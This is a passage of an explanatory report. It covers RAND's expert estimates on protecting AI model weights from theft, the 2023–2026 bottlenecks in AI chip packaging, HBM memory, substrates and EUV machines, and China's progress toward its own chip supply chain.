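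RAND's summary lists urgent measures that developers had not yet fully adopted, including keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and having outsiders run realistic break-in tests. RAND thought most of these measures would take about a year if developers made them a priority.

### How good were the estimates?

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They scored how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack vector, from 1 (a chance of up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). RAND then showed them provisional scores, asked for corrections and held workshops to debate them in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND set the final scores by judging where opinion centred rather than by calculating averages.

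The scores rise steeply with the attacker's resources. In RAND's table, no attack vector has the top score for amateurs or lone professionals, but two have it for criminals and insiders, nine for standard state operations and 20 for top-priority ones.

The experts assumed an average technology company with defences at about SL1, and they counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. Stealing a model would usually require several such successes against better defences, so these scores are not probabilities of theft. But attackers can try more than once. RAND treats a vector with a score of 1 as infeasible when it assigns defences to levels, though that score could mean a 10% chance of success. Ten independent attempts at 10% each would have a 65% chance of at least one success.

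Expert judgement is most reliable for weaker attackers. Nevo said that security companies see tens of thousands of amateur and opportunistic attacks a year, so experts can check their opinions against a long record. They have much less evidence about attacks by states. Many of the national security experts told RAND that most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate based only on public cases would therefore be too low, and outsiders cannot check one that relies on secret cases.

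RAND's inconsistent counts also show how approximate its results are. It puts the number of attack vectors feasible only for states at eight in one place and "about a dozen" in another, while its table shows nine.

The scores are a reasonable guide to which attackers are more dangerous and which gaps a company should close first. They cannot establish that a laboratory with every SL4 measure would keep out a foreign intelligence service, because nobody had built and tested such a laboratory. RAND says that the lists of measures are not a standard.

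In a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) had experts give yes-or-no ratings to both attacks and defences, then calculated the gaps between them. This more structured method makes the scoring easier to follow, but the inputs are still opinions. The study also covers the research ideas behind a model, which the 2024 report left out and which can leak in a conversation. Unlike stolen weights, which work immediately, a stolen idea is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

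### Can anyone keep a file in daily use from a state?

Some of RAND's experts thought, with good reason, that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A commercial model has to serve customers over the internet, so its developer cannot keep the weights entirely offline. States have also broken into organisations with large security budgets. In an operation that began in 2019, a group linked to Russian intelligence used a software supplier to enter more than 200 organisations, including Microsoft and several US government departments. Nevo said the group went unnoticed for about 14 months.

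RAND largely accepted the objection for the strongest attackers, writing that nobody could yet use standard products and practices to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. But Nevo rejected the conclusion that protection was useless, and pointed out that countries had sought some secrets without getting them. This is hard to verify, since a successful theft may stay hidden for decades. At the other extreme, some experts thought SL3 was enough against everyone. Nevo thought the record of breaches was clear enough to rule out relying on standard industry practice alone.

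The better argument for protection is that it reduces the number of attackers who can succeed. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. A laboratory at SL4 would force such a state to use a top-priority operation, and would stop most criminals, terrorists and less capable states. Reducing the number of successful attackers matters most if the fear is that someone will use a model to cause mass harm, because every additional group with a copy adds to the danger.

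Keeping out criminals helps less if the aim is to stay ahead of a rival state, but delaying a theft is still useful. A stolen model loses some of its value when better ones appear, although Nevo thought a theft could still advance the thief by years.

RAND's timetable was the weaker part of its case. In December 2023, Nevo told VentureBeat that AI models could plausibly become important to national security within two years. The defences needed against the strongest states might take five years from 2024. On those estimates, states would have reason to make stealing the models a top priority more than three years before developers could protect them from such an attack.

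## The shortage moves from packaging to memory to lithography, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, AI developers struggled to buy the accelerators they needed to train and run their models. ChatGPT had set off a rush for Nvidia's H100, and TSMC could not package the chips fast enough. Its CoWoS packaging has been in short supply since 2023, according to TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026). As TSMC expanded, memory became harder to get than packaging, and by late 2026 ASML also expected to fall behind its customers' orders.

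### How CoWoS joins logic to memory

An accelerator exchanges data with each HBM stack over more than a thousand wires. The wires on an ordinary circuit board are too wide and too far apart to fit that many, but those on a CoWoS interposer are fine enough. In the first version of CoWoS, the interposer is one large piece of silicon that a factory patterns with lithography, like a chip, but it has no transistors. CoWoS-L, the version in Blackwell, uses small silicon bridges where two parts meet and a cheaper organic material elsewhere.

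The full name, chip on wafer on substrate, follows the order of assembly. A machine first places the dies and memory stacks on the interposer wafer, lining up thousands of tiny solder bumps on each with the wafer's wiring, and heat joins them. The factory then fills the gaps with resin, grinds the back of the wafer to reach the vertical connections inside it, and cuts the wafer into packages. It mounts each package on a substrate, a small multilayer board with coarser wiring that leads to the server's circuit board.

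Each part that the machine places is another chance to ruin the package. If every placement succeeds with probability *p*, a package with *n* parts works with probability

packaging yield = *p*ⁿ

A Blackwell accelerator has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, for a total of ten parts. If 99.5% of placements succeed, 95% of the packages work. With 20 parts, the figure falls to 90%. Large packages also tend to warp, because silicon and organic materials expand by different amounts when they heat up.

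Larger packages also use interposer wafers faster. A 12-inch wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so if it holds 16 Blackwells, each takes up about 4,400 square millimetres, including the waste around the edge. If a successor needed twice the area, the same packaging line would produce about half as many. TSMC's capacity, which analysts count in wafers, can therefore grow much faster than the number of accelerators it packages.

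Newer chips also take longer to test. Blackwell reportedly needs three to four times as long as Hopper, the generation of the H100, and Rubin, Blackwell's successor, could need up to seven times as long, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

### How HBM works and why it needs so many wafers

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in almost every computer. Its manufacturers grind DRAM dies very thin, stack eight, 12 or 16 of them on a base die, and connect them with copper columns that run through the silicon. The stack sits within millimetres of the logic, so it can have many more connections than an ordinary memory module:

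bandwidth in bytes per second = data connections × bits per second on each ÷ 8

An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data connections that each carry 6.4 billion bits a second, for a total of 819 gigabytes a second. HBM4, which Rubin uses, has 2,048 connections.

The columns and the extra circuits for moving data take up space that could hold memory, so each wafer stores fewer bits. Stacking reduces output further because one bad die or connection can spoil a whole stack. If each layer has a 99% chance of working after assembly, only 89% of 12-layer stacks work.

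Micron said in 2024 that HBM3E, then the newest kind of HBM, needed about three times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM for the same number of bits. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the ratio at about four, according to a summary by the financial site Longport. At a ratio of four, if a memory maker moves 10% of its wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, those wafers hold a quarter as many bits, and the company's total output of bits falls by 7.5%. Demand for accelerators therefore also makes memory scarcer for phones and computers. Newer generations of HBM will put more pressure on total memory capacity, according to *Samsung'dan da kötü haber* (2026), from the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber.

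Packaging was easier to expand than memory. TSMC could install packaging machines within months of ordering them, and by Epoch AI's figures its CoWoS capacity grew from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. A memory maker that runs out of factory space has to build a new fab, which takes two to three years. Memory makers were also reluctant to build because their industry had swung between booms and gluts for decades, and SK Hynix had made a large loss as recently as 2023.

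### What Epoch AI measured

To find out which component held back production in 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of each component went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. Because production takes time, it compared the year's accelerators with logic wafers made between September 2024 and August 2025, and with HBM and packaging from a period that began about two months before the calendar year.

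| Component | Basis of the supply estimate | Supply for 2025 accelerators | Share taken by the four designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic (3–5 nm) | TSMC's revenue divided by estimated wafer prices, plus about 10% for other foundries | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | About 12% |
| HBM | Micron's published estimates of the market | $31.6 billion | Over 90% |
| CoWoS | Analysts' estimates of monthly capacity | 580,000–625,000 wafers | Over 90% |

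Epoch AI calculated demand starting from its estimates of how many accelerators each company sold. For Nvidia and AMD, it added the chips and parts in their inventories, which also use up supply. It then used die sizes, yields and the memory in each chip to work out how many wafers and how much HBM the designers needed. Many of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gave each a range, drew random values from the ranges many times, and reported the median result.

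The three shares are therefore rough estimates. Epoch AI left out Google's and Amazon's inventories, for example, so its figures for those companies are probably a little low. But the gap between logic and the other components is much larger than the likely errors. An error in the number of accelerators sold would raise or lower all three shares together, and the yield or supply figure for one component would have to be wrong by a factor of about seven to close the gap.

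The HBM makers had sold out, and large customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the EUV machines to equip them. This is stronger evidence of a shortage than accelerator designers' high shares of HBM purchases, because HBM has few other uses and they would take most of it even in a glut.

In Epoch AI's quarterly figures, packaging was the first limit. The four designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025. As TSMC expanded, the designers' share fell to roughly 80–85%. Meanwhile, their share of HBM jumped in the first quarter of 2025 and kept rising.

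Part of that jump came from the loss of Chinese customers. Samsung shipped an estimated seven million HBM stacks to China in December 2024, just before American export controls closed that market. The four American designers used nearly all of the supply by the second half of 2025, even though the loss of Chinese buyers should have left more HBM for everyone else.

They did so partly because each accelerator held more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200, a late version of the H100. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. HBM's share of component costs grew from roughly half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025.

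### Memory sells out years ahead

By October 2025, SK Hynix had sold all the memory it would make in 2026 (Jacobs, 2025, *SK Hynix sells out DRAM, NAND, and HBM capacity into 2026*). A year later, the company said its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029. It said demand for its HBM was twice what it could supply, and it expected the shortage to last through 2030 (CNA, *SK Hynix unveils US$75 billion shareholder return plan after posting record profit*).

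SK hynix's claim that its memory is booked through 2029 includes orders that customers were still discussing, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). Signed long-term contracts with 14 customers covered just over half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. These contracts include deposits to ensure that customers follow through, as Lee (2026) reported for the Korean news agency Newspim. The price can still move with the market within an agreed range, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026).

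Samsung was more cautious. It had sold all its HBM4 for 2027, DonanımHaber reports, and expected the memory market to stay tight through 2028. Samsung's shares fell as much as 6.2% that morning, and analysts blamed the shorter forecast and the lack of new payments to shareholders, according to Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026). SK Hynix's shares had risen 11% the day before.

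Suppliers gain from talk of scarcity because it raises their share prices and encourages customers to sign long contracts and accept higher prices. Their forecasts for 2029 or 2030 therefore deserve less weight than what customers are already paying. SK Hynix's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 83.3 trillion won (about $62 billion), or 80% of its revenue, up from 11.4 trillion won a year earlier. That margin would be very hard to sustain if buyers could find the memory elsewhere. However, memory prices were rising more slowly by then, partly because phone and computer makers were buying less.

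To increase memory supply, SK Hynix planned to have its M15X fab at full capacity by the end of 2026 and the first phase of a new site at Yongin in full operation in 2027. It planned to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025, according to Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*.

The consultancy Cortex Advisory argues that the real limit is now Nvidia's approval process. Each generation of HBM has to match a particular accelerator, so a supplier must pass Nvidia's tests before it can sell any. In June 2026 Nvidia approved HBM4 from all three manufacturers, but early estimates put SK Hynix's share of Rubin orders at 60–70% and Samsung's at 20–30%, according to TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026). Approval determines which supplier earns the most. It limits the number of accelerators only if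 a supplier without approval has capacity to spare, but by October SK Hynix and Samsung were turning orders away or had sold out for 2027.

### Packaging starts to catch up

Packaging can stay tight in 2026 even as the shortage eases, because a 10% gap between supply and demand is enough for a supplier to raise prices. In June, TrendForce expected the gap for CoWoS to narrow from about 20% early in the year to about 10% by its end, TechSoda reports. A month later, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, still called capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In October, TSMC was reportedly considering a price rise of up to 20%.

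Forecasts suggest that TSMC's CoWoS capacity will come close to meeting demand in 2027. The research firm DIGITIMES expects customers to need an average of about 180,000 wafers a month that year, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Industry estimates cited by Tom's Hardware put TSMC's capacity at just over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. If these are year-end figures and TSMC expands at a steady pace, its average for 2027 will be about 167,000, or 7% below demand. TrendForce's higher estimate for the end of 2026, 120,000–140,000, would bring the average to between 174,000 and 184,000, roughly matching demand.

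TSMC's expansion of packaging output depends on its equipment arriving on time. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports that suppliers need at least seven to nine months to deliver packaging equipment and that in July they were still waiting for TSMC to divide its orders among them. TSMC usually bargains hard over equipment prices, but in 2026 it reportedly accepted the existing ones to avoid delay.

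Customers also have more alternatives than in 2023. The packaging companies ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States offer methods similar to CoWoS. DIGITIMES expects demand for these methods to reach 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times the 2026 level, mainly because AMD and Nvidia are sending the two companies server processors that TSMC lacks the capacity to package. Intel's method, EMIB, embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate instead of using an interposer. Amazon plans to use EMIB for some of its Trainium 3 accelerators in the first half of 2027, and Google plans to use it for a TPU in 2028. GlobalFoundries has agreed to make interposers for TSMC in the United States, but only from 2028.

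Even so, DIGITIMES expects TSMC to package 86% of the 26 million high-end accelerators that it forecasts for 2027.

### Substrates and glass cloth

The substrate under the interposer has also become scarce. It spreads out the wiring, because the contacts on a die are micrometres apart while those on a circuit board are up to millimetres apart. Manufacturers build it from layers of copper wiring separated by an insulating film. The Japanese food company Ajinomoto, which developed the film from its work on amino acids, has at least 95% of the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of ABF substrates in data center silicon in 2026* (2026). Bigger packages need wider substrates with more layers, so demand for film rises faster than the number of chips.

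Goldman Sachs expects a shortfall in these substrates of about 10% in late 2026, roughly doubling each year to reach 42% in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts critical chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*. Ajinomoto plans to raise capacity by about 50% by 2030, and its next plant may not open until around 2032.

Many substrates also contain T-glass, a glass-fibre cloth that helps keep large packages flat because it expands very little when heated. The main supplier is the Japanese company Nittobo. *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan* (Li, 2026) reports that the company is investing another 20 billion yen to raise capacity to 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029, but that the shortage continues. The investment is about $127 million, less than half the price of a typical EUV machine. T-glass is cheap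 compared with an accelerator, but without enough of it, manufacturers can't make the substrates that use it, and the chips can't be mounted.

These shortages have already reduced some companies' sales. Intel told American regulators that it could not meet all the demand for its data-centre processors in the third quarter of 2026 because it lacked substrates. It then committed between $5.3 billion and $6.1 billion to secure more, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Substrate shortages emerge as AI chip market's new bottleneck*. The substrate manufacturer Samsung Electro-Mechanics is building new lines with financial help from its customers, but production will not start until September 2028 in South Korea and June 2030 in Vietnam.

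Nvidia is better protected than most buyers. TrendForce reports that it recognised the shortages early and reserved large amounts of T-glass, substrates and HBM, while Google lacked some components. Nvidia has since made agreements with three substrate makers, one of which, Unimicron, is considering expanding its capacity 2.5-fold over three years, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI demand triggers massive PCB shortage for PC makers* (2026). For now, the substrate shortage probably affects who can build accelerators more than how many the industry builds. Goldman Sachs's forecast implies that this could change by 2028, though customers are now paying for capacity that may ease the shortage.

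### Advanced logic becomes scarce

In 2025 accelerator designers could still outbid phone makers for TSMC's logic wafers. That has become harder because Nvidia and others moved their accelerators from 4 nm to 3 nm in late 2025 and 2026, before most makers of phone and computer processors had left 3 nm for 2 nm. They all wanted the same node at once. Few could switch to Samsung or Intel, because both were behind TSMC at 3 nm and a designer generally has to choose a process one to three years before production.

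AI has also grown too large to keep expanding mainly by taking manufacturing capacity from other products. In a March 2026 interview, Patel said Nvidia was now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. According to Patel, when Google asked TSMC for more TPUs in late 2025, TSMC replied that it was sold out for 2026 and could perhaps find another 5–10%.

Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that both 3 nm and 2 nm capacity were short by the third quarter of 2026. TSMC was reportedly planning to charge 5–10% more for advanced wafers in 2027, and still more to customers who wanted extra wafers.

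TSMC is expanding, but more slowly than some of its customers would like. By July it forecast that it would need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had originally estimated. In October it raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its budget for fabs and equipment unchanged at $60–64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Elon Musk complained that TSMC, Samsung and Micron expand only as fast as is comfortable for them, which is much too slow for him, and announced his own factory, Terafab. Intel has joined the project, which has not yet produced a chip.

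### How many wafers can ASML's machines print?

New fabs for advanced logic and memory need EUV machines. In April 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, promised to avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck "by all possible means". Van Gerven (2026) recounts in *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* that ASML could meet only about half of demand at the height of the Covid-19 boom and had since prepared to expand. Six months after his promise, Fouquet said that planned output for 2027 and 2028 would fall short.

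ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and expected to make about 65 in 2026. It plans to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027, to about 85 machines, and may raise it by another 30% in 2028, to about 110, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Even that will not be enough, so ASML is looking for ways to make perhaps a dozen more in 2028.

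The number of finished wafers that one machine can support in a year is

finished wafers = wafers per hour × 8,760 hours × uptime ÷ EUV layers per wafer

ASML rates its current model at 230 wafers an hour. A wafer passes through the machine once for each EUV layer, and TSMC's 3 nm process has just over 20 of them, according to Peter Wennink, Fouquet's predecessor, in Tom's Hardware's *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology*. Patel puts uptime, the share of the time that a machine is available for work, at about 90%. With 20 layers, that gives

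230 × 8,760 × 0.9 ÷ 20 ≈ 91,000 wafers a year

This is an upper limit. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* specifies the rated speed at a light dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, and fabs often use a higher dose, which slows the machine. Machines also sit idle until wafers, masks and measurements are ready. Patel assumes 75 wafers an hour in practice, which lowers the result to about 30,000 finished wafers a year.

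| Year | EUV machines made | Finished 3 nm wafers a year at 230 an hour | At 75 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 5.9 million | 1.9 million |
| 2027 (planned) | 85 | 7.7 million | 2.5 million |
| 2028 (planned) | 110 | 10.0 million | 3.3 million |

Actual production supports the lower figures. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC made about three million wafers at 3–5 nm for the accelerators and other chips of 2025. TSMC had 130 EUV machines in mid-2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools*. Even if every wafer had needed 20 exposures, 130 machines with 90% uptime would have averaged only about 59 wafers an hour. The 5 nm wafers needed fewer exposures, and TSMC added machines, which would lower the average further. But it also used some machines for research and other nodes, which would raise the average for the rest.

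The calculation covers only the machines ASML makes in a given year, not those already in use. Patel estimates that chipmakers had 250 to 300 in early 2026, so 65 more would increase the number by about a quarter. New machines also can't be used immediately, because ASML takes each one apart for shipping, and reassembling and testing it at the fab takes months.

Existing machines are also getting faster. TSMC doubled the number of wafers that each of its machines processes in a day between 2019 and 2024. Uptime, which averaged around 75% in 2019, has also improved, according to AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TWINSCAN Machine Uptime*. ASML sells upgrades for installed machines and plans to introduce a model in early 2027 that can process 260 wafers an hour. A more powerful light source should raise the rate to 330 by 2030, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*.

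Newer chips will use up part of that gain because they have more EUV layers. TrendForce reports that Samsung's 3 nm process has 20 EUV layers, its 2 nm process has in the high 20s, and its 1.4 nm process should have more than 30. With 28 layers instead of 20, the same machine supports 29% fewer finished wafers.

The table also assumes that all the machines print 3 nm logic, but memory makers use EUV too, and they accounted for 46% of ASML's sales of all types of equipment in the third quarter of 2026. Not every finished wafer is for AI, and none of these figures is adjusted for chips that fail.

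Patel uses a similar calculation to estimate how much AI computing the machines can support. Operators measure the size of data centres by electrical power, and Patel estimates that one gigawatt of Rubin accelerators takes 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, 6,000 of 5 nm logic and 170,000 of DRAM. Together these wafers need about two million EUV exposures, which would take three and a half machines a year. At that rate, if AI companies got all the machines, the 65 of 2026 could support about 19 gigawatts of new accelerators a year, and the 110 planned for 2028 could support about 31.

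Patel concludes from this that ASML will be the main limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029. The ASML machines needed for a gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished data centre costs about $50 billion, so customers could easily afford more machines. But ASML and its suppliers need years to train specialists and expand. Even with aggressive expansion, Patel expects output of only a little over 100 machines a year by the end of the decade.

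ASML's plans had exceeded that forecast by October, when it was aiming for 110 or more in 2028. Fouquet also said that suppliers, including the optics maker Zeiss, were not holding ASML back, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). The supply of EUV machines is limited over two or three years, but nobody can say precisely what the limit will be in 2030. The first part of ASML's new factory in Eindhoven will not open until 2029, so the company is shortening assembly times in the meantime.

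### What limits output now

Memory is the most likely limit on the number of accelerators in late 2026. SK Hynix, the largest HBM supplier, reports twice as much demand as it can meet, while analysts put the shortfall in packaging at only about 10%. SK Hynix's figure may overstate the shortage, because the company has an interest in reporting scarcity and worried customers may ask for more than they need. But prices also suggest that memory is the scarcest component, since buyers pay enough to make it far more profitable than any other. Extra packaging capacity doesn't help a designer who has no HBM to put in the package.

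Advanced logic will probably be the next bottleneck. If the memory makers suddenly doubled their HBM output, Nvidia and Google would soon run out of 3 nm wafers. Delays in data-centre construction and power supply could also limit how quickly customers can use accelerators, but not how many the factories can make.

The shortage of EUV machines does not yet limit output in the same way. TSMC said in July that it did not expect a lack of equipment to hold back its expansion, and chipmakers cannot install machines until they have buildings for them. ASML's shortfall will matter in 2027 and 2028, when fabs now under construction are ready for equipment. It will affect both memory and logic, because SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron and TSMC are competing for the same machines. Terafab could ease the chip shortage for TSMC's customers, but it would also compete for EUV machines and could make that shortage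 worse.

### The danger of building too much

All these expansion plans depend on AI companies continuing to spend. Fabs take years to build, and their owners have to pay for them whether or not customers still want the chips. If AI spending fell in 2028, the memory and logic shortages could end before some of the new fabs opened.

Investors were already worried in the autumn of 2026. SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak despite the record profits, and the company postponed the stock-market listing of its American subsidiary Solidigm. Ganglani reports that the Bank of Korea estimated South Korea's exports could fall as much as $100 billion short of earlier forecasts if large American technology companies cut back. In the same weeks, the cost of insuring American technology companies' debt against default reached a record.

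Suppliers have tried to pass some of the risk to their customers. ASML now asks for deposits that its finance chief, Roger Dassen, describes as "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels. It also refuses orders for 2029 and 2030 until it knows more about what customers will be ready to use. Samsung wants long-term contracts to cover 60–70% of its production by 2030.

These commitments make a sudden collapse less likely but still possible. About half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028 is not under contract, and a customer in financial trouble may prefer losing a deposit to paying for chips it can't use. The company says it will adjust the size and timing of its investments as the market changes. That caution protects it from a glut, but buyers will wait longer for memory if demand holds up.

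## China builds a supply chain of its own, 2020 to 2026

Chinese chip companies face export controls on top of the worldwide shortages. They cannot legally buy EUV machines or advanced HBM, and TSMC has been unable to make Huawei's designs since 2020. The Chinese government had already made self-reliance in chips a goal of its Made in China 2025 plan, and it has since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the industry, according to the German broadcaster DW. Huawei became the central force in that effort after the United States sanctioned it in 2019, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China.

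News of a Chinese breakthrough can refer to a prototype, a working tool or volume production. A prototype shows that a machine can work, while a working tool makes saleable chips in a customer's fab. Volume production requires many of these tools, running month after month at commercially viable yields. ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes in 2006 and took another 12 years to reach volume production.

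| Product | Main Chinese makers | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic at about 7 nm | SMIC | Volume production, with low yields |
| Ordinary DRAM | CXMT | Volume production |
| HBM | CXMT, XMC | Early volume production, about two generations behind |
| Etching and deposition machines | Naura, AMEC, Piotech | Working tools; share of advanced fabs unclear |
| DUV immersion machines | A state-owned group in Shanghai | First machines for customers |
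| EUV machines | A state project that Huawei coordinates | Prototype that makes light but no chips |

### Advanced logic without EUV

SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that makes 7 nm logic in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. The company prints the finest layers with repeated DUV exposures. Its best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin fits 224 million, according to a study of Huawei's chips by Epoch AI. Lee (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that a phone processor made with N+3 improved on density but was still much less efficient than foreign chips.

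SMIC also discards many more chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, put its 7 nm yield at 26%, compared with 90% for TSMC, according to Heffernan in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Such figures depend on the size of the die. If defects fall at random,

die yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × die area in square centimetres)

In an example from Epoch AI, a phone chip of 137 square millimetres has a 70% yield. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 18% at 665 square millimetres and 35% at 400. Huawei's 2025 accelerators each had two dies of 665 square millimetres, and its 2026 accelerators have two of 400. The smaller dies would roughly double the yield, but they leave each accelerator with less silicon for computation.

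In early 2026 Chinese chipmakers produced fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers, presumably a month, and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). Huawei's newest accelerators would use only part of the existing output. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million Ascend 950 accelerators in 2026. These would need about 6,000 wafers a month, assuming that 80% of the packages work and that each wafer provides about 37 good dies of 400 square millimetres, a 26% yield.

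However, making 40 million phone processors at a 70% yield would take another 10,000 wafers a month. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) reports that fifteen companies are competing for SMIC's capacity to make AI chips. Huawei's smaller rivals may therefore run short of logic wafers even if Huawei does not.

### Memory limits Huawei's output

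Huawei's tightest constraint is HBM. The memory maker CXMT had 9.5% of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Heffernan reports, but it has only begun to make HBM in quantity. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that a smaller company, XMC, makes about a tenth as much.

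Chinese companies bought around 13 million HBM stacks before the American ban of December 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of them in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend accelerators that year, nearly twice as many as in 2025, with memory from several sources:

| Accelerator | Units in 2026 | Memory bandwidth | Probable source of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
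| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 1.6 TB/s | Non-HBM memory, possibly from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 3.2 TB/s | Stockpiled Samsung HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 4 TB/s | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 4 TB/s | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of these accelerators have Chinese HBM. The smuggling figure is little more than a guess, since Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. Huawei designed the 950PR around its shortage of HBM. The chip uses slower but more plentiful memory, so it suits the part of inference in which a model reads the user's input, because that step takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory. Writing the answer needs more bandwidth, so Huawei reserves its HBM for the 950DT, which is better at that step.

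### How far Huawei is behind Nvidia

Huawei's Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000. That is about half the TPP of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Measured by computing power, Epoch AI puts Huawei's total output for 2026 at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's at 23 million, so Huawei's is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

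If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would be much lower. Epoch AI breaks that gap into two factors:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte

In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total gap of almost 200 times. By 2028 CXMT's expansion should cut the memory gap to 11 times, but Nvidia's faster chips should raise the gap in computing power per gigabyte to 9 times, leaving a total gap of about 100 times. The 2028 forecast is uncertain because Nvidia has not decided how much memory its chips that year will have. Epoch AI calculates that even with very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12–18% of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028.

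Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its new Atlas 950 system links up to 8,192 accelerators, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. Unlike Nvidia's 72, Huawei's accelerators cannot all exchange data at full speed at once, so its programmers have to keep most traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei says its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, will arrive in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. An earlier launch will add little to total output unless Huawei can find HBM for the new chip.

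### Chinese chipmaking machines

China has its own makers of etching and deposition machines, including Naura, AMEC and Piotech. Nobody outside the industry knows how much of SMIC's most advanced production depends on Chinese tools. According to American Affairs, the industry has become steadily harder to assess. One reason is that China's commerce ministry blacklisted TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, for reporting that TSMC had made Huawei designs through a third party.

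China began producing its own immersion DUV lithography machines in July 2026, moving from prototypes towards limited commercial use, according to Li's *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (2026). The makers reportedly planned five machines for 2026 and 20 for 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT as the first customers (CNews, *США принуждают главную мировую компанию в сфере микроэлектроники прекратить сотрудничать с Китаем*). China imported 95 DUV machines in 2025.

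An earlier Chinese machine is a reason for caution about the new ones. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which is helping to build them, announced a 28 nm immersion tool in 2023, but Heffernan writes that no fab has ever used it. The new machines will count as working tools once customers run them for months with good overlay and few breakdowns.

Chinese fabs have gained time by stockpiling equipment. CXMT and the flash memory maker YMTC have enough ASML machines in storage for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). But IO+ reports that yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's servicing.

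### The EUV prototype

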